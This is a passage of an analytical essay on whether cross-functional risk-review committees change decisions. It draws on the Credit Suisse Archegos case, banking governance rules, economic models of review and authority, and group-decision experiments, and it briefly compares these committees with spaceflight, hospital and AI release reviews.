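# Do cross-functional risk reviews change decisions? Evidence from banks, other high-stakes organisations and AI developers

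## How risk-review forums are organised and what they are for

A risk-review forum is a standing meeting at which people from several units of an organisation examine the risks of something it proposes to do or is already doing. Banks hold such meetings on large loans, trading clients and new products. Space agencies hold them before a launch, hospitals on difficult cases, and AI developers before they release a model. Some members want the activity to go ahead because they sell, build or run it. Others work in risk, compliance, law or finance and are accountable for the risks. Unlike informal consultation, a forum has fixed members, a written charter or terms of reference, an agenda and minutes.

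A risk-review meeting changes a decision when it leads the organisation to stop, delay, redesign or attach conditions to something it would otherwise have done as planned. Its ability to do this depends first on its formal powers, which vary considerably between committees.

### Advice, approval and veto

An advisory forum makes a recommendation that the decision-maker, typically an executive, may accept or ignore. An approval gate is a point that a proposal cannot pass without the forum's consent. A veto is the right to stop a proposal that does not need the forum's approval. Both gates and vetoes allow a forum to block a proposal, but if the forum does not act, the proposal is held up at a gate and goes ahead under a veto.

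Approval also makes the approver partly responsible for the result. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of banking supervisors, discusses this problem in a footnote on the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads a bank's independent risk function. A CRO who sits on the loan approval committee learns about exposures early, but is awkwardly placed to criticise a loan after approving it. Some banks therefore prefer to give the CRO only a veto.

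A briefing has none of these powers, even when it happens in a committee room with the same people. One way to tell a review from a briefing is to ask what would have happened if the meeting had ended without agreement. If every activity on the agenda would have continued unchanged, and nobody had to answer the members' objections, the meeting was a briefing.

This distinction is hard to apply to activities already under way. A forum can hold back a new product before launch, and the Basel Committee wants a bank to delay one until it can manage the risks properly. But an existing client relationship continues unchanged unless a forum issues an instruction and a manager carries it out.

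### Three lines and a ladder of committees

Banks divide risk work into what supervisors call three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, where traders, lenders and their managers take risks and remain accountable for them. The second consists of risk and compliance functions that are independent of the business. They measure and monitor risks, set or propose limits, and raise objections. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work. American supervisors use the same scheme. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assigns separate roles to front line units, independent risk management and internal audit in its guidelines for large national banks. JPMorgan Chase likewise says that its business lines own their risks and that it expects every employee to identify risks and escalate them to someone with more authority.

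In most of a bank's risk-review forums, the first line meets the second. The third line normally takes no part in the decision and examines the forum afterwards. Under the Basel Committee's principles, auditors should have access to the minutes of every consultative and decision-making body in the bank.

Large banks arrange these forums in a hierarchy. The highest is the board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee risk for the whole firm. Its work is mostly general. It advises the board on risk appetite (how much risk of each type the bank will accept), reviews risk policies, and hears from the CRO about limits and breaches. The tasks the Basel Committee lists for it do not include reviewing individual transactions.

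One rung down are management risk committees, in which executives and specialists review risks in running the business. At Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, a capital allocation and risk management committee had the job of passing important risk information from the divisions up to the executive board's risk forum, according to Risk.net's article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*. Below or beside such bodies sit the specialists:

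- A credit committee approves loans and other credit exposures.
- An asset and liability committee watches the mismatch between what the bank owns and what it owes, chiefly in interest rates and funding.
- A counterparty committee reviews trading clients who could default on the bank.
- A new-product committee examines products and markets that the bank has not handled before.

Staff announcements suggest how many such bodies one firm can have. In Goldman Sachs' *Joshua Schiffrin to Become Global Head of Risk* (2026), one executive sits on five committees and councils, including a risk committee for one business, the Firmwide Risk Council and the Firmwide Asset Liability Committee. Another announcement (Goldman Sachs, 2026) lists a colleague as a member of five firmwide committees, including those for risk appetite and enterprise risk. Shared members can carry information from one level to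 another, but they can also mean that the same few people review a matter several times.

Working committees sit at the lowest level, and the board rarely sees them. *Crafting board committees to drive optimal risk governance* (Wilson, 2024) describes how Atlantic Union Bank, a regional American bank with $24 billion in assets, split one such committee in two because it covered both technology risk and operational risk and had too little time for either. Staff polled the old members, recruited business-unit leaders and specialists, and wrote charters from existing templates. The charters allow each committee to name one person responsible for a risk event, set a timetable for the remedy, and send matters beyond its authority to a higher body. Wilson, who works in the bank's risk function and advocates the new design, gives no example of a decision that either committee changed.

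### The path of one exposure

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests private wealth, and it traded like a hedge fund. A special committee of the bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents, and few public sources trace one exposure through a bank so closely. The investigators blamed people and culture and found no lack of risk controls and processes as such. The bank's committee structure can therefore serve as an example, although other banks name and staff their committees differently.

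The review path began in the bank's Prime Services unit, which held swaps with Archegos. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos any rise in a share's price, and Archegos paid the bank any fall. Archegos also deposited collateral, known as margin. Traders set the margin rate, but a risk team inside the business had to approve it. The same team monitored whether Archegos stayed within its limits.

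The second line wrote the main paper on the client. Once a year a credit analyst reviewed the fund and rated it with a model that gave equal weight to quantitative measures, such as capital and spare cash, and qualitative ones, such as how easily the fund could sell its holdings. The analyst then recommended two limits. One capped potential exposure, an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most the bank stood to lose if the fund defaulted. The other capped exposure under a stress scenario in which share prices fell 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan. During 2020 Archegos's limits were $20 million for potential exposure and $250 million for stress exposure.

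Trading continued after these limits were breached, and individual officers ruled on the resulting requests for exceptions. In October 2020 the credit team asked a British subsidiary, which held the swaps on its books, to raise its stress ceiling for Archegos from $400 million to $900 million until 11 November. A senior officer there supported the request and forwarded it to the subsidiary's CRO, who approved it. Early in 2021 the credit team proposed a potential-exposure limit of $50 million, which the investment bank's CRO had to sign because it was five times the maximum in the bank's guidance for a fund with that rating. In the autumn of 2020 one man held both CRO posts, and he also co-chaired the committee that reviewed the riskiest trading clients.

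Credit Suisse set up the Counterparty Oversight Committee after a fund's collapse cost it $214 million. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it, and its members included heads of trading businesses, senior credit and market-risk officers, and compliance staff. They met about once a month for some 90 minutes and usually reviewed four or five clients. The credit-risk department proposed most of these clients. Members typically received the papers no more than 24 hours before the meeting. The papers had a page or two on each client, covering its trading strategy, the revenue it brought in and the main risk figures.

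Archegos was on the agenda of the first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The meeting papers showed a stress exposure of $921 million at the end of August and revenue of $9.7 million for the year to date. The credit team and the head of the business's own risk team presented the case together. The two co-heads of Prime Services, whose unit dealt with Archegos, were not members and were not invited.

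The minutes recorded an "Action/Decision" for each client. In September, the action on Archegos was for the credit team to report any changes and bring the client back at a future meeting, with no date set. In March 2021, it was for the business to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to dynamic margining, under which the bank recalculates collateral as the client's positions change. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the business was to ask for another $250 million in margin. The head of the business's risk team was the task's "owner", with a target date in April.

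Those two entries show the difference between informing and deciding more clearly than the committee's title does. After the September meeting, every contract with Archegos could continue on its existing terms, just as it could have after a briefing. The March entry set out a required change, a fallback and who was responsible for both. It was a decision in form, although the bank never collected the $250 million and Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

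If the committee's members could not agree, the matter went under its terms of reference to the chief executive of the investment bank and one other senior officer of the group. A matter they agreed on therefore went no further, however large the exposure. Banks can also tie escalation to other triggers, such as a breach of a numerical limit, which apply even when all the members agree. The Basel Committee wants banks to have rules for handling breaches of limits, including escalation and notice to the board. It also wants the CRO to have unrestricted access to the board or its risk committee.

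Archegos also appeared in the papers of several other risk committees at Credit Suisse, often as one name on a list of large hedge-fund exposures, with figures four to six weeks old. Senior managers received weekly reports that showed the exposure growing. In practice, the papers and reports were briefings, because they informed people with authority but included no request for action.

### What the forums are meant to achieve

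The oldest argument for bringing units together is that each knows something the others do not. Credit Suisse divided information this way by design. The credit analyst could see a fund's total capital and cash reserves. The risk team in the business was given only a broad range for the capital, because the figures were confidential and traders might have used them, but it spoke with the client regularly and knew its trades. The Basel Committee warns against "silos" (business lines or legal entities that run in isolation) because they lead to decisions made separately from the rest of the bank.

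Besides pooling facts for people who lack them, risk-review forums aim to provide independent challenge to people who have the facts but also have an interest in interpreting them favourably. Under the Basel principles, risk staff should therefore stay out of revenue generation, and a bank should set their pay independently of the business lines they oversee. Their task includes influencing and, where necessary, challenging decisions that create material risk. The board's chair should also encourage critical discussion and make sure that members can voice dissent.

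A forum that sees many cases can also hold them to one standard. The board states its appetite for risk, the CRO translates it into limits, and committees compare clients or products against those limits. Exceptions are then easy to recognise, at least if the same body sees enough of them. Wilson's charters were also meant to create accountability. When a problem crosses several business lines, the committee appoints one person to deal with it, which cuts short the negotiation over whose problem it is.

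Finally, forums produce a record for supervisors. When a colleague asked Wilson why the full board needed to approve a committee so far down the hierarchy, she said the company had to be able to show regulators that the board kept proper oversight of risk. This purpose is legitimate, since a supervisor cannot attend every meeting. But it is also the only purpose a forum can fulfil completely without changing any decisions, so a full set of minutes is weak evidence that a forum influences them.

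The aims can conflict. People who know that a supervisor may read the minutes may speak less freely, and a larger membership brings in more knowledge but leaves each member less responsible for the result. At Credit Suisse, members of the Counterparty Oversight Committee generally told the investigators that they did not expect to focus on clients outside their own business line, so the wide membership added less knowledge than someone reading the list of members would expect.

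### What the banking rules demand

In the United States, the risk-committee requirement comes from section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Federal Reserve implements that section through Regulation YY, according to the purpose clause of *12 CFR Part 252*. An earlier version, the Federal Reserve's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*, applied to listed companies with at least $10 billion in assets. The July 2026 edition of *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* sets a higher threshold, with a risk-committee requirement for bank holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and a wider set of standards from $100 billion upwards. It also has parallel parts for foreign banks.

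The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) sets out the rules for the larger group. The risk committee must be an independent committee of the board with no other function, and must work under a written charter approved by the board. It approves and periodically reviews the company's risk policies and oversees how the company applies them. It must meet and receive a report from the CRO at least quarterly, and keep full records, including of its risk-management decisions. The chair may not have worked for the company in the previous three years or belong to the immediate family of a recent executive officer. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

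The Basel Committee's principles are broader but less binding. They date from July 2015, and each country's authorities decide how to apply them, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. Under the principles, systemically important banks should have a board risk committee with a majority of independent members and an independent chair who chairs neither the board nor any other committee. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, and the bank should publicly disclose a CRO's removal. The principles include dissenting opinions in their examples of what the full board should record, but not in their examples for committees, which mention recommendations and decisions.

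The rules set their weakest requirements for expertise. Rossi (2024), in *Are Board Risk Committees Up to the Task*, examined the 58 members of the risk committees at the ten largest American banks and counted 103 kinds of experience among them, of which 19.4% concerned financial risk management in a bank. One person could count several times, so the figure is not a share of members. Rossi, a former CRO of a lending business, wants these seats to go to practitioners. Risk.net's article *Bank boards* found a former CRO on the risk committees of only four of 15 large global banks, the same number as six years earlier. Yet several current and former CROs told its reporters that directors now questioned them far harder than before the financial crisis. These are the CROs' impressions, and nobody had measured whether the harder questions led to different decisions.

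American law thus regulates risk review most closely at the top of the organisation. The Federal Reserve's rule on risk committees does not require committees for credit, counterparties or new products, although these committees review most individual proposals. The Basel Committee does call for approval processes for new products and for large, complex transactions, with input from the risk function, but it leaves the form of those processes to the bank.

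### The same parts in other organisations

Spaceflight, medicine and AI development combine these parts differently. At a flight readiness review, managers and engineers certify that a vehicle and its crew are ready, and the launch cannot go ahead until they consent. At a hospital case conference, such as the weekly meeting of cancer specialists, clinicians discuss a patient and recommend a treatment. In an AI release review, a developer's staff weigh a new model's test results before the public can use the model, though the arrangements differ between companies. The table shows the usual form of each.

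| | Bank counterparty committee | Spaceflight readiness review | Hospital case conference | AI release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter under review | A trading client, usually with positions already open | A launch or another flight milestone | One patient's diagnosis and treatment | A new model before release |
| People in the room | Business heads, risk officers, compliance staff | Programme managers, engineers, safety and medical officers | Surgeons, physicians, radiologists, pathologists, nurses | Researchers, safety and security staff, product managers |
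| Usual power | Instructs the business; positions stay open meanwhile | Approval gate | Advice | Often advice to executives |
| Final say | The committee, or senior executives if it cannot agree | The senior official in charge of the review | The treating doctor and the patient | The company's leadership |
| Record | Minutes with an action and an owner | Signed statement of readiness | Note in the patient's file | Internal recommendation, with some test results made public |

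## How a review could change a decision, and how one could tell

A forum that can block proposals will still let most of them through if nothing its members learn changes whether the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a proposal brings a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it causes harm, which has probability p. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. A decision-maker who cares only about the average should therefore proceed when p is below G/(G + L).

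With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%. If a review raises the estimated probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the average value of going ahead falls from 8.9 to 4.5. The members should still proceed, even though they now believe the risk is five times what they had thought. A review that raises the estimate to 30% changes the decision, because going ahead would then lose 23 on average.

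The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the possible loss were 500, the threshold would be about 2%, and the rise from 1% to 5% would be enough to justify stopping. A manager who shares fully in the gain but feels only a tenth of the loss of 100 has a threshold of 50%. This manager and a risk officer can agree that the probability of harm is 30% and still disagree about what to do.

A condition is easier to justify than a refusal. A safeguard that costs 2 and cuts the probability of harm from 5% to 1% raises the value of the proposal from 4.5 to 6.9, so a forum should require it even though it has no reason to stop the proposal. In general, a safeguard is worth having when the cut in the probability of harm, multiplied by G + L, exceeds its cost.

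### How many people should have to agree

Reviewers make mistakes, and the number who must agree determines how those mistakes combine. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models an organisation that passes a proposal if at least k of its n reviewers vote for it. Each reviewer is more likely to pass a good proposal than a bad one. If q is the probability that a reviewer passes a given type of proposal, the probability that the organisation passes it is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

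Suppose one reviewer passes 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. Two reviewers who must both approve pass 64% of the good (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of the bad (0.3 × 0.3). A majority of three passes 89.6% of the good and 21.6% of the bad, better than the single reviewer on both counts. The last three columns of the table show the average value per submitted proposal, with a gain of 10 for each good proposal that passes and a loss of 100 for each bad one that passes.

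| Rule | Good passed | Bad passed | Value if 1% are bad | Value if 5% are bad | Value if 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, all pass | 100% | 100% | 8.9 | 4.5 | −23.0 |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 7.6 | 6.1 | −3.4 |
| Two, either can approve | 96% | 51% | 9.0 | 6.6 | −8.6 |
| Two, both must agree | 64% | 9% | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 8.7 | 7.4 | −0.2 |

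The best rule depends on the share of proposals that are bad. When 30% are bad, only the pair who must both agree earn anything. When 1% are bad, most of these rules do worse than no review because they turn away too many good proposals, and the laxest rule gains about 0.1 before the cost of the reviewers' time. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude, in general terms, that any scrutiny is undesirable when the stock of proposals is nearly perfect. They separate good stocks from poor ones at the point where accepting every proposal without review would earn nothing, which is again the threshold G/(G + L).

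A hierarchy of committees can follow either of the two-reviewer rules. If a proposal must pass both levels, the outcome is the same as when two reviewers must agree, though the upper level has less work because it reviews only what the lower level has passed. If a proposer can take a refused proposal to a second committee and needs only one approval, the organisation has adopted the lax rule, perhaps without noticing.

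All these percentages assume that reviewers err independently. Real reviewers often read the same paper by the same analyst. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases, the pair passes 19.5% of bad proposals instead of 9%, and if the second always copies, the pair does no better than one person. At Credit Suisse, members of the Counterparty Oversight Committee worked from the same page or two on each client, so the committee probably made fewer separate judgements than it had members.

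Shared incentives also reduce the gain. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers all want what the organisation wants and differ only in what they perceive. Reviewers whose bonuses depend on the same revenue are likely to forgive the same flaws. The model also leaves out discussion, since each reviewer only says yes or no. Reviewers who meet could do better by pooling facts, though groups often fail to do this in experiments where each member holds a different piece of the answer.

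### Why a forum may change nothing

A person can have the right to decide without controlling what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn what several possible projects would yield. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because a project picked blindly could be much worse.

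A committee in the superior's place has the right to overrule the proposers every time. If it forms its own view in one case out of ten, and the proposers know enough to form theirs in eight out of ten, the committee's preference prevails in 10% of cases and the proposers' in 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 18%, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

Aghion and Tirole show that when a superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent, the superior has less time to investigate and real authority shifts to the subordinate. When several superiors share the benefit of a decision, each may also leave the reading to the others. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Credit Suisse's committee was in much the same position, because its members typically had the papers for no more than a day.

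But a superior may have good reason to intervene rarely. If she overrules her subordinates too readily, they stop looking for good projects, so she may prefer a reputation for intervening only when the matter is important.

A committee that lacks information could ask the proposers for it, but they have an interest in the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that an informed adviser whose preferences differ from the decision-maker's reports only a range in which the truth lies. The report tends to be more informative when their preferences are closer.

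*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) uses a simple version of this model. Suppose the right size for a trading position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trader knows the right size but always wants 0.1 more. If the committee believed exact figures, the trader would add 0.1 to each, so the committee cannot believe them. The trader can credibly convey only whether the right size is above or below 0.3. The committee then chooses the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the right size is exactly 0.3, the trader wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point the trader prefers the smaller position and above it the larger, and so has no reason to misreport the range. A trader who wanted 0.25 more could not credibly convey anything about the right size.

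Inviting more advisers does not necessarily help. Krishna and Morgan find that when two advisers are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. Advisers with opposite biases do improve the decision, unless both are extreme. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that a chance of rebuttal can bring out everything the advisers know. This is an argument for including both risk officers, who may be too cautious because they get the blame for losses, and traders who are too keen. The argument is weaker in practice because the model assumes that both advisers know all the facts, whereas a risk officer may depend on the trader for them.

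Better papers and better-chosen members would help a forum meant to influence decisions, but some forums may exist for another reason. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argue that organisations adopt structures that outsiders regard as proper, and that these structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. Safety departments are among their examples. Because the official structure often suits the daily work poorly, organisations separate the two, which they call decoupling. Inspection becomes ceremonial, people overlook anomalies to save face, and managers avoid collecting data on results. A decoupled risk committee would meet on schedule and keep full minutes while the business made its decisions elsewhere.

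Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the output, as with schools. Risk review fits this fairly well, since its main output is avoided losses. Their theory also implies that organisations in the same industry will have similar structures but different practices. If so, a bank's committee chart is weak evidence of how the bank takes decisions.

Power (2004) made a related criticism of risk management itself in *The risk management of everything*. In a lecture of the same title, which LSE published as a briefing, he argued that organisations increasingly manage risk defensively, to guard against the "secondary" risk that the people handling the original risk will be blamed. A reviewer worried about blame has good reason to record that he raised a concern, but less reason to press it until somebody acts. Power's argument concerns a general trend, so it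 cannot establish how any particular committee behaves.

### Counting the decisions that changed

To count changed decisions, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the forum, and nobody can observe the latter. The minutes are a poor substitute. In an invented example, a forum reviews 100 proposals in a year. It stops three that would otherwise have gone ahead, attaches conditions to 12 and passes 85 as submitted. In ten of the 12, the business had already planned to do what the conditions require. Proposers had redesigned eight of the 85 before submitting them, for fear of a refusal.

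| Outcome in the forum's log | Proposals | Decisions the forum changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Passed with conditions | 12 | 2 |
| Passed as submitted | 85 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 13 |

The log records 15 interventions, and the forum changed 13 decisions. The totals are close only by coincidence, because just five decisions appear in both counts. The other ten logged changes would have happened anyway, and the log omits eight redesigns that the forum caused. Without those redesigns, the log would still show 15 interventions, but the forum would have changed only five decisions.

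The eight redesigns are anticipatory changes, made before the meeting because proposers expected the forum to object. A manager who drops an idea, expecting the forum to reject it, leaves even less trace, because the idea is never submitted and so is not among the 100. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, noted that the structure of approval affects which projects an organisation can choose from. The effect need not be good, since proposers may also abandon sound projects that are hard to explain, or split a large one into parts small enough to escape review.

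One way to improve on the log is to have proposers write down their full plan just before the meeting, then compare it with the decision, as some studies of hospital case conferences do. In the example, the comparison would expose the ten empty conditions and give a count of five. It would still miss the eight redesigns, because the plan would already contain them.

Randomisation has the same problem if it comes too late. Suppose an organisation reviews a randomly chosen half of its finished proposals. Proposers who did not know which ones would be chosen would have prepared them all with the forum in mind. The comparison would then measure the effect of the meeting but not the effect of expecting one. To capture both, the organisation would have to tell some units in advance that they were exempt, which few would dare to do with their largest risks. Researchers can instead compare similar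 organisations with and without a forum, or one organisation before and after it sets one up. But organisations often create committees after a loss, when they would have become more careful anyway.

Interviews and drafts can reveal changes made in anticipation of a review, since a proposer may remember what was cut from the first version and why. But memory is unreliable, and both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, because forum members want credit and proposers may prefer to say they always intended the safer design.

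Much of the detailed evidence comes from disasters, which are a skewed sample. Power observes in *The everyday life of risk management* that disasters attract the inquiries and become the teaching cases. Proposals that a review forum stopped rarely get an inquiry, so a collection of inquiry reports would make even an effective forum look useless.

### What a low refusal rate can show

A refusal rate alone does not show whether a forum is lax or deters weak proposals. Two forums could each refuse three proposals in 100, one because its members sign nearly everything and catch only the worst cases, and the other because proposers fear it so much that they repair or drop weak proposals before anyone else sees them.

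Rare refusals can also be very valuable. Suppose a review finds a 1% probability of harm in nine proposals out of ten and a 30% probability in the tenth. With the gain of 10 and loss of 100, refusing the tenth avoids an expected loss of 23. This raises the average value of a proposal by 2.3, from 5.7 without the review to 8.0 with it.

A high refusal rate does not prove good judgement either. If 5% of proposals are bad, the single reviewer who passes 80% of the good and 30% of the bad will refuse 19 good proposals and 3.5 bad ones in every 100, so more than four in five refusals are mistakes. The reviewer is still worth having, because a bad proposal loses ten times what a good one gains.

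If a forum has gone a long time without refusing a proposal or imposing a new condition, its meetings have changed nothing directly, and any effect must come from proposers anticipating its review. That effect is likely to fade as they learn that the forum always agrees.

The refusal rate also limits how many bad proposals the forum can have caught. If it refuses one proposal in 100, and five of the 100 were bad, it caught at most one of the five. But it is hard to know how many were bad, because losses can take years to appear, and a proposal with a 1% probability of harm will occasionally end in a loss even though approving it was right.

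## Experiments on groups that review risky choices

Laboratory researchers can give the same problem to many groups under different conditions, which provides a comparison that real organisations lack. The problem usually has a known best answer, so researchers can also tell whether a group chose well, which is rarely possible with a loan or a launch. These experiments cannot show that any particular committee changes decisions, but they can test the reasons for expecting it to.

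### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists use hidden profile tasks to test how well groups combine what their members know. In these tasks, each member holds facts that the others lack, and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling them.

Suppose a trader, a credit analyst and a lawyer must decide whether to accept a client. Seven facts count against the client and four count in its favour, and all are equally important. The setting is invented, but the distribution of facts in the table comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985).

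| Member | Facts against | Facts in favour | Preference before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D | Accept |
| Credit analyst | 1, 4, 5 | A, B, C, D | Accept |
| Lawyer | 1, 6, 7 | A, B, C, D | Accept |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | A, B, C, D | Refuse |

Each member knows three facts against the client and the same four in its favour, so all three arrive ready to accept. If they shared everything they knew, they would have seven facts against the client and four in its favour, and they would refuse.

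Stasser and Titus expected discussion to fall short of this, because more people can mention a fact that everyone knows. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average, the members would then discuss 2.6 facts in the client's favour and 2.5 against. The discussion would favour the client more if people mainly mention facts that support the view they arrived with, as Stasser and Titus also expected.

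To test these ideas, they gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths, while B and C had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read about only two of A's strengths but all four of his weaknesses. Together, the members of each of these groups still had all the facts, and everyone was told in the instructions that other members might have different information.

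Candidate A won in 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the 38 groups that had to pool their facts. The seven pooling groups that chose A all had at least two members who preferred him before the discussion. Stasser and Titus had split some groups between supporters of B and supporters of C, hoping that their disagreement would bring out A's merits, but these groups chose A no more often than the rest.

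Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members had to combine facts that were spread among them than when everyone had the same information. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of the discussion on facts everyone knew, but they did not necessarily make better decisions.

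Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much its members discussed information that not all of them had beforehand. Longer discussion is therefore a poor sign of a better review. A risk committee whose members all comment on the same two-page paper could have a lively discussion and gain very little from it. The results also suggest collecting each unit's own facts and putting them in everyone's papers before the meeting. At Credit Suisse, where the credit analyst and the business's risk team each saw a different part of Archegos's finances, this would have meant relaxing the bank's confidentiality rules.

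### Dissent on request and in earnest

Another remedy is to assign someone to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one or more members criticise a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, they also build a rival proposal on opposite assumptions. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in laboratory groups. Both led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were keener to work together again. This matters for a standing committee, because its members must keep working together and other people must carry out its decisions.

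Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that people decided better with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. The benefit is less clear when the best answer depends on facts scattered among group members. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more of both shared and unshared information than groups that talked freely. If Winquist and Larson are right, only the extra unshared information could have improved decisions.

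A sincere dissenter may be more useful than one playing devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of devil's advocacy did. The result doesn't show that a group would then choose the right solution.

Questioning proposals is part of a bank risk officer's job, but the officer may also sincerely believe the objections. If traders see those objections as a routine part of the role, they may discount them much as they would a devil's advocate's, though none of these experiments tested this.

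### Groups against individuals

Groups have trouble pooling facts, but they often decide better than individuals when everyone sees the same evidence. The best-known demonstration is *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000). Alan Blinder had come to think of committees as slow to act while he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. To test this, he and Morgan had students, most of them from Princeton, perform two tasks alone and in groups of five.

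In the first task, on monetary policy, students set the interest rate for a simulated economy and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At an unannounced moment, a lasting change in demand pushed unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points, and students had to tell this apart from random movements almost as large. Their score for each quarter was 100 − 10|U − 5| − 10|π − 2|, where U is the unemployment rate and π is inflation. For example, they scored 85 with unemployment at 5.6% and inflation at 2.9%. Students lost 10 points each time they changed the interest rate, which discouraged constant adjustment.

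The second task had no economic content. A computer drew balls from a virtual urn that began half red and half blue and then shifted to 70% of one colour. Students had to name that colour, and they lost a point for each draw they waited after the shift. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. Groups scored 86.8 on average and individuals 83.7. Blinder and Morgan calculated that the best strategy could not average more than 89.25, so groups closed over half of the gap between individuals and the best strategy. In the monetary task, groups beat individuals by almost the same margin.

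Groups were also about as quick as individuals. In the urn task they waited 6.6 draws after the shift, against 6.4 for individuals, a difference that could be due to chance. But Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data people wanted before they acted, not the time they took, so their finding does not address the complaint that a committee takes weeks to convene.

If five people each made independent errors 15.7% of the time, their majority would be correct about 97% of the time. The groups fell well short of that, probably because all five members watched the same draws, so an unlucky run misled them together. The voting rule made practically no difference. The calculations for approval structures imply that requiring everyone's consent makes a group much stricter, but they assume separate votes, and these students could talk before deciding.

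In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) repeated the monetary task at the London School of Economics and again found that committees of five did better than individuals. Some of the improvement came from majority voting, and a significant further part came from members sharing information and watching how the others voted.

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, then gave the task to 252 Berkeley students. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. The leader was the student who had scored highest alone. Leaders could break ties and earned double points but, unlike the head of a bank's trading business, had no say over the others' pay or prospects.

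These tasks reward accuracy and provide little evidence about appetite for risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found that groups tended overall to make riskier choices than individuals. Having several people carry out a review therefore does not by itself make the review cautious.

### From the laboratory to the committee room

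Most laboratory groups consist of students who meet once to solve a problem with a known answer. Real committees differ from them in ways that could make them better or worse at pooling what they know.

Groups probably pool facts better when some members know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew one another did best when members held critical clues separately. A committee that meets every month may therefore pool facts better than the students did.

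Higher stakes would not necessarily fix the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the students had a financial incentive to find the best option and all wanted the same thing from it, yet most groups still chose an inferior one. Members of a bank committee often want different things. A trader whose bonus depends on a client has a reason to keep quiet about bad news that the students did not have, and a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a superior who decides on promotions. A real committee also has no answer sheet, so its members may hear a decisive fact without recognising it as decisive. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often real committees go wrong, but members of real committees probably also talk mostly about what they all know.

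### Credit committees in a Colombian bank

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) avoids many of these doubts because its experiment took place inside a bank and concerned real loans. The researchers worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to very small businesses, and changed what its credit committees knew about randomly chosen applicants.

BancaMia's loans averaged less than $1,300, and its borrowers had no audited accounts. A loan officer gathered the figures in person, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. The officer then took the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. This group was narrower than most risk-review forums, but it did include people other than the officer who had found the client.

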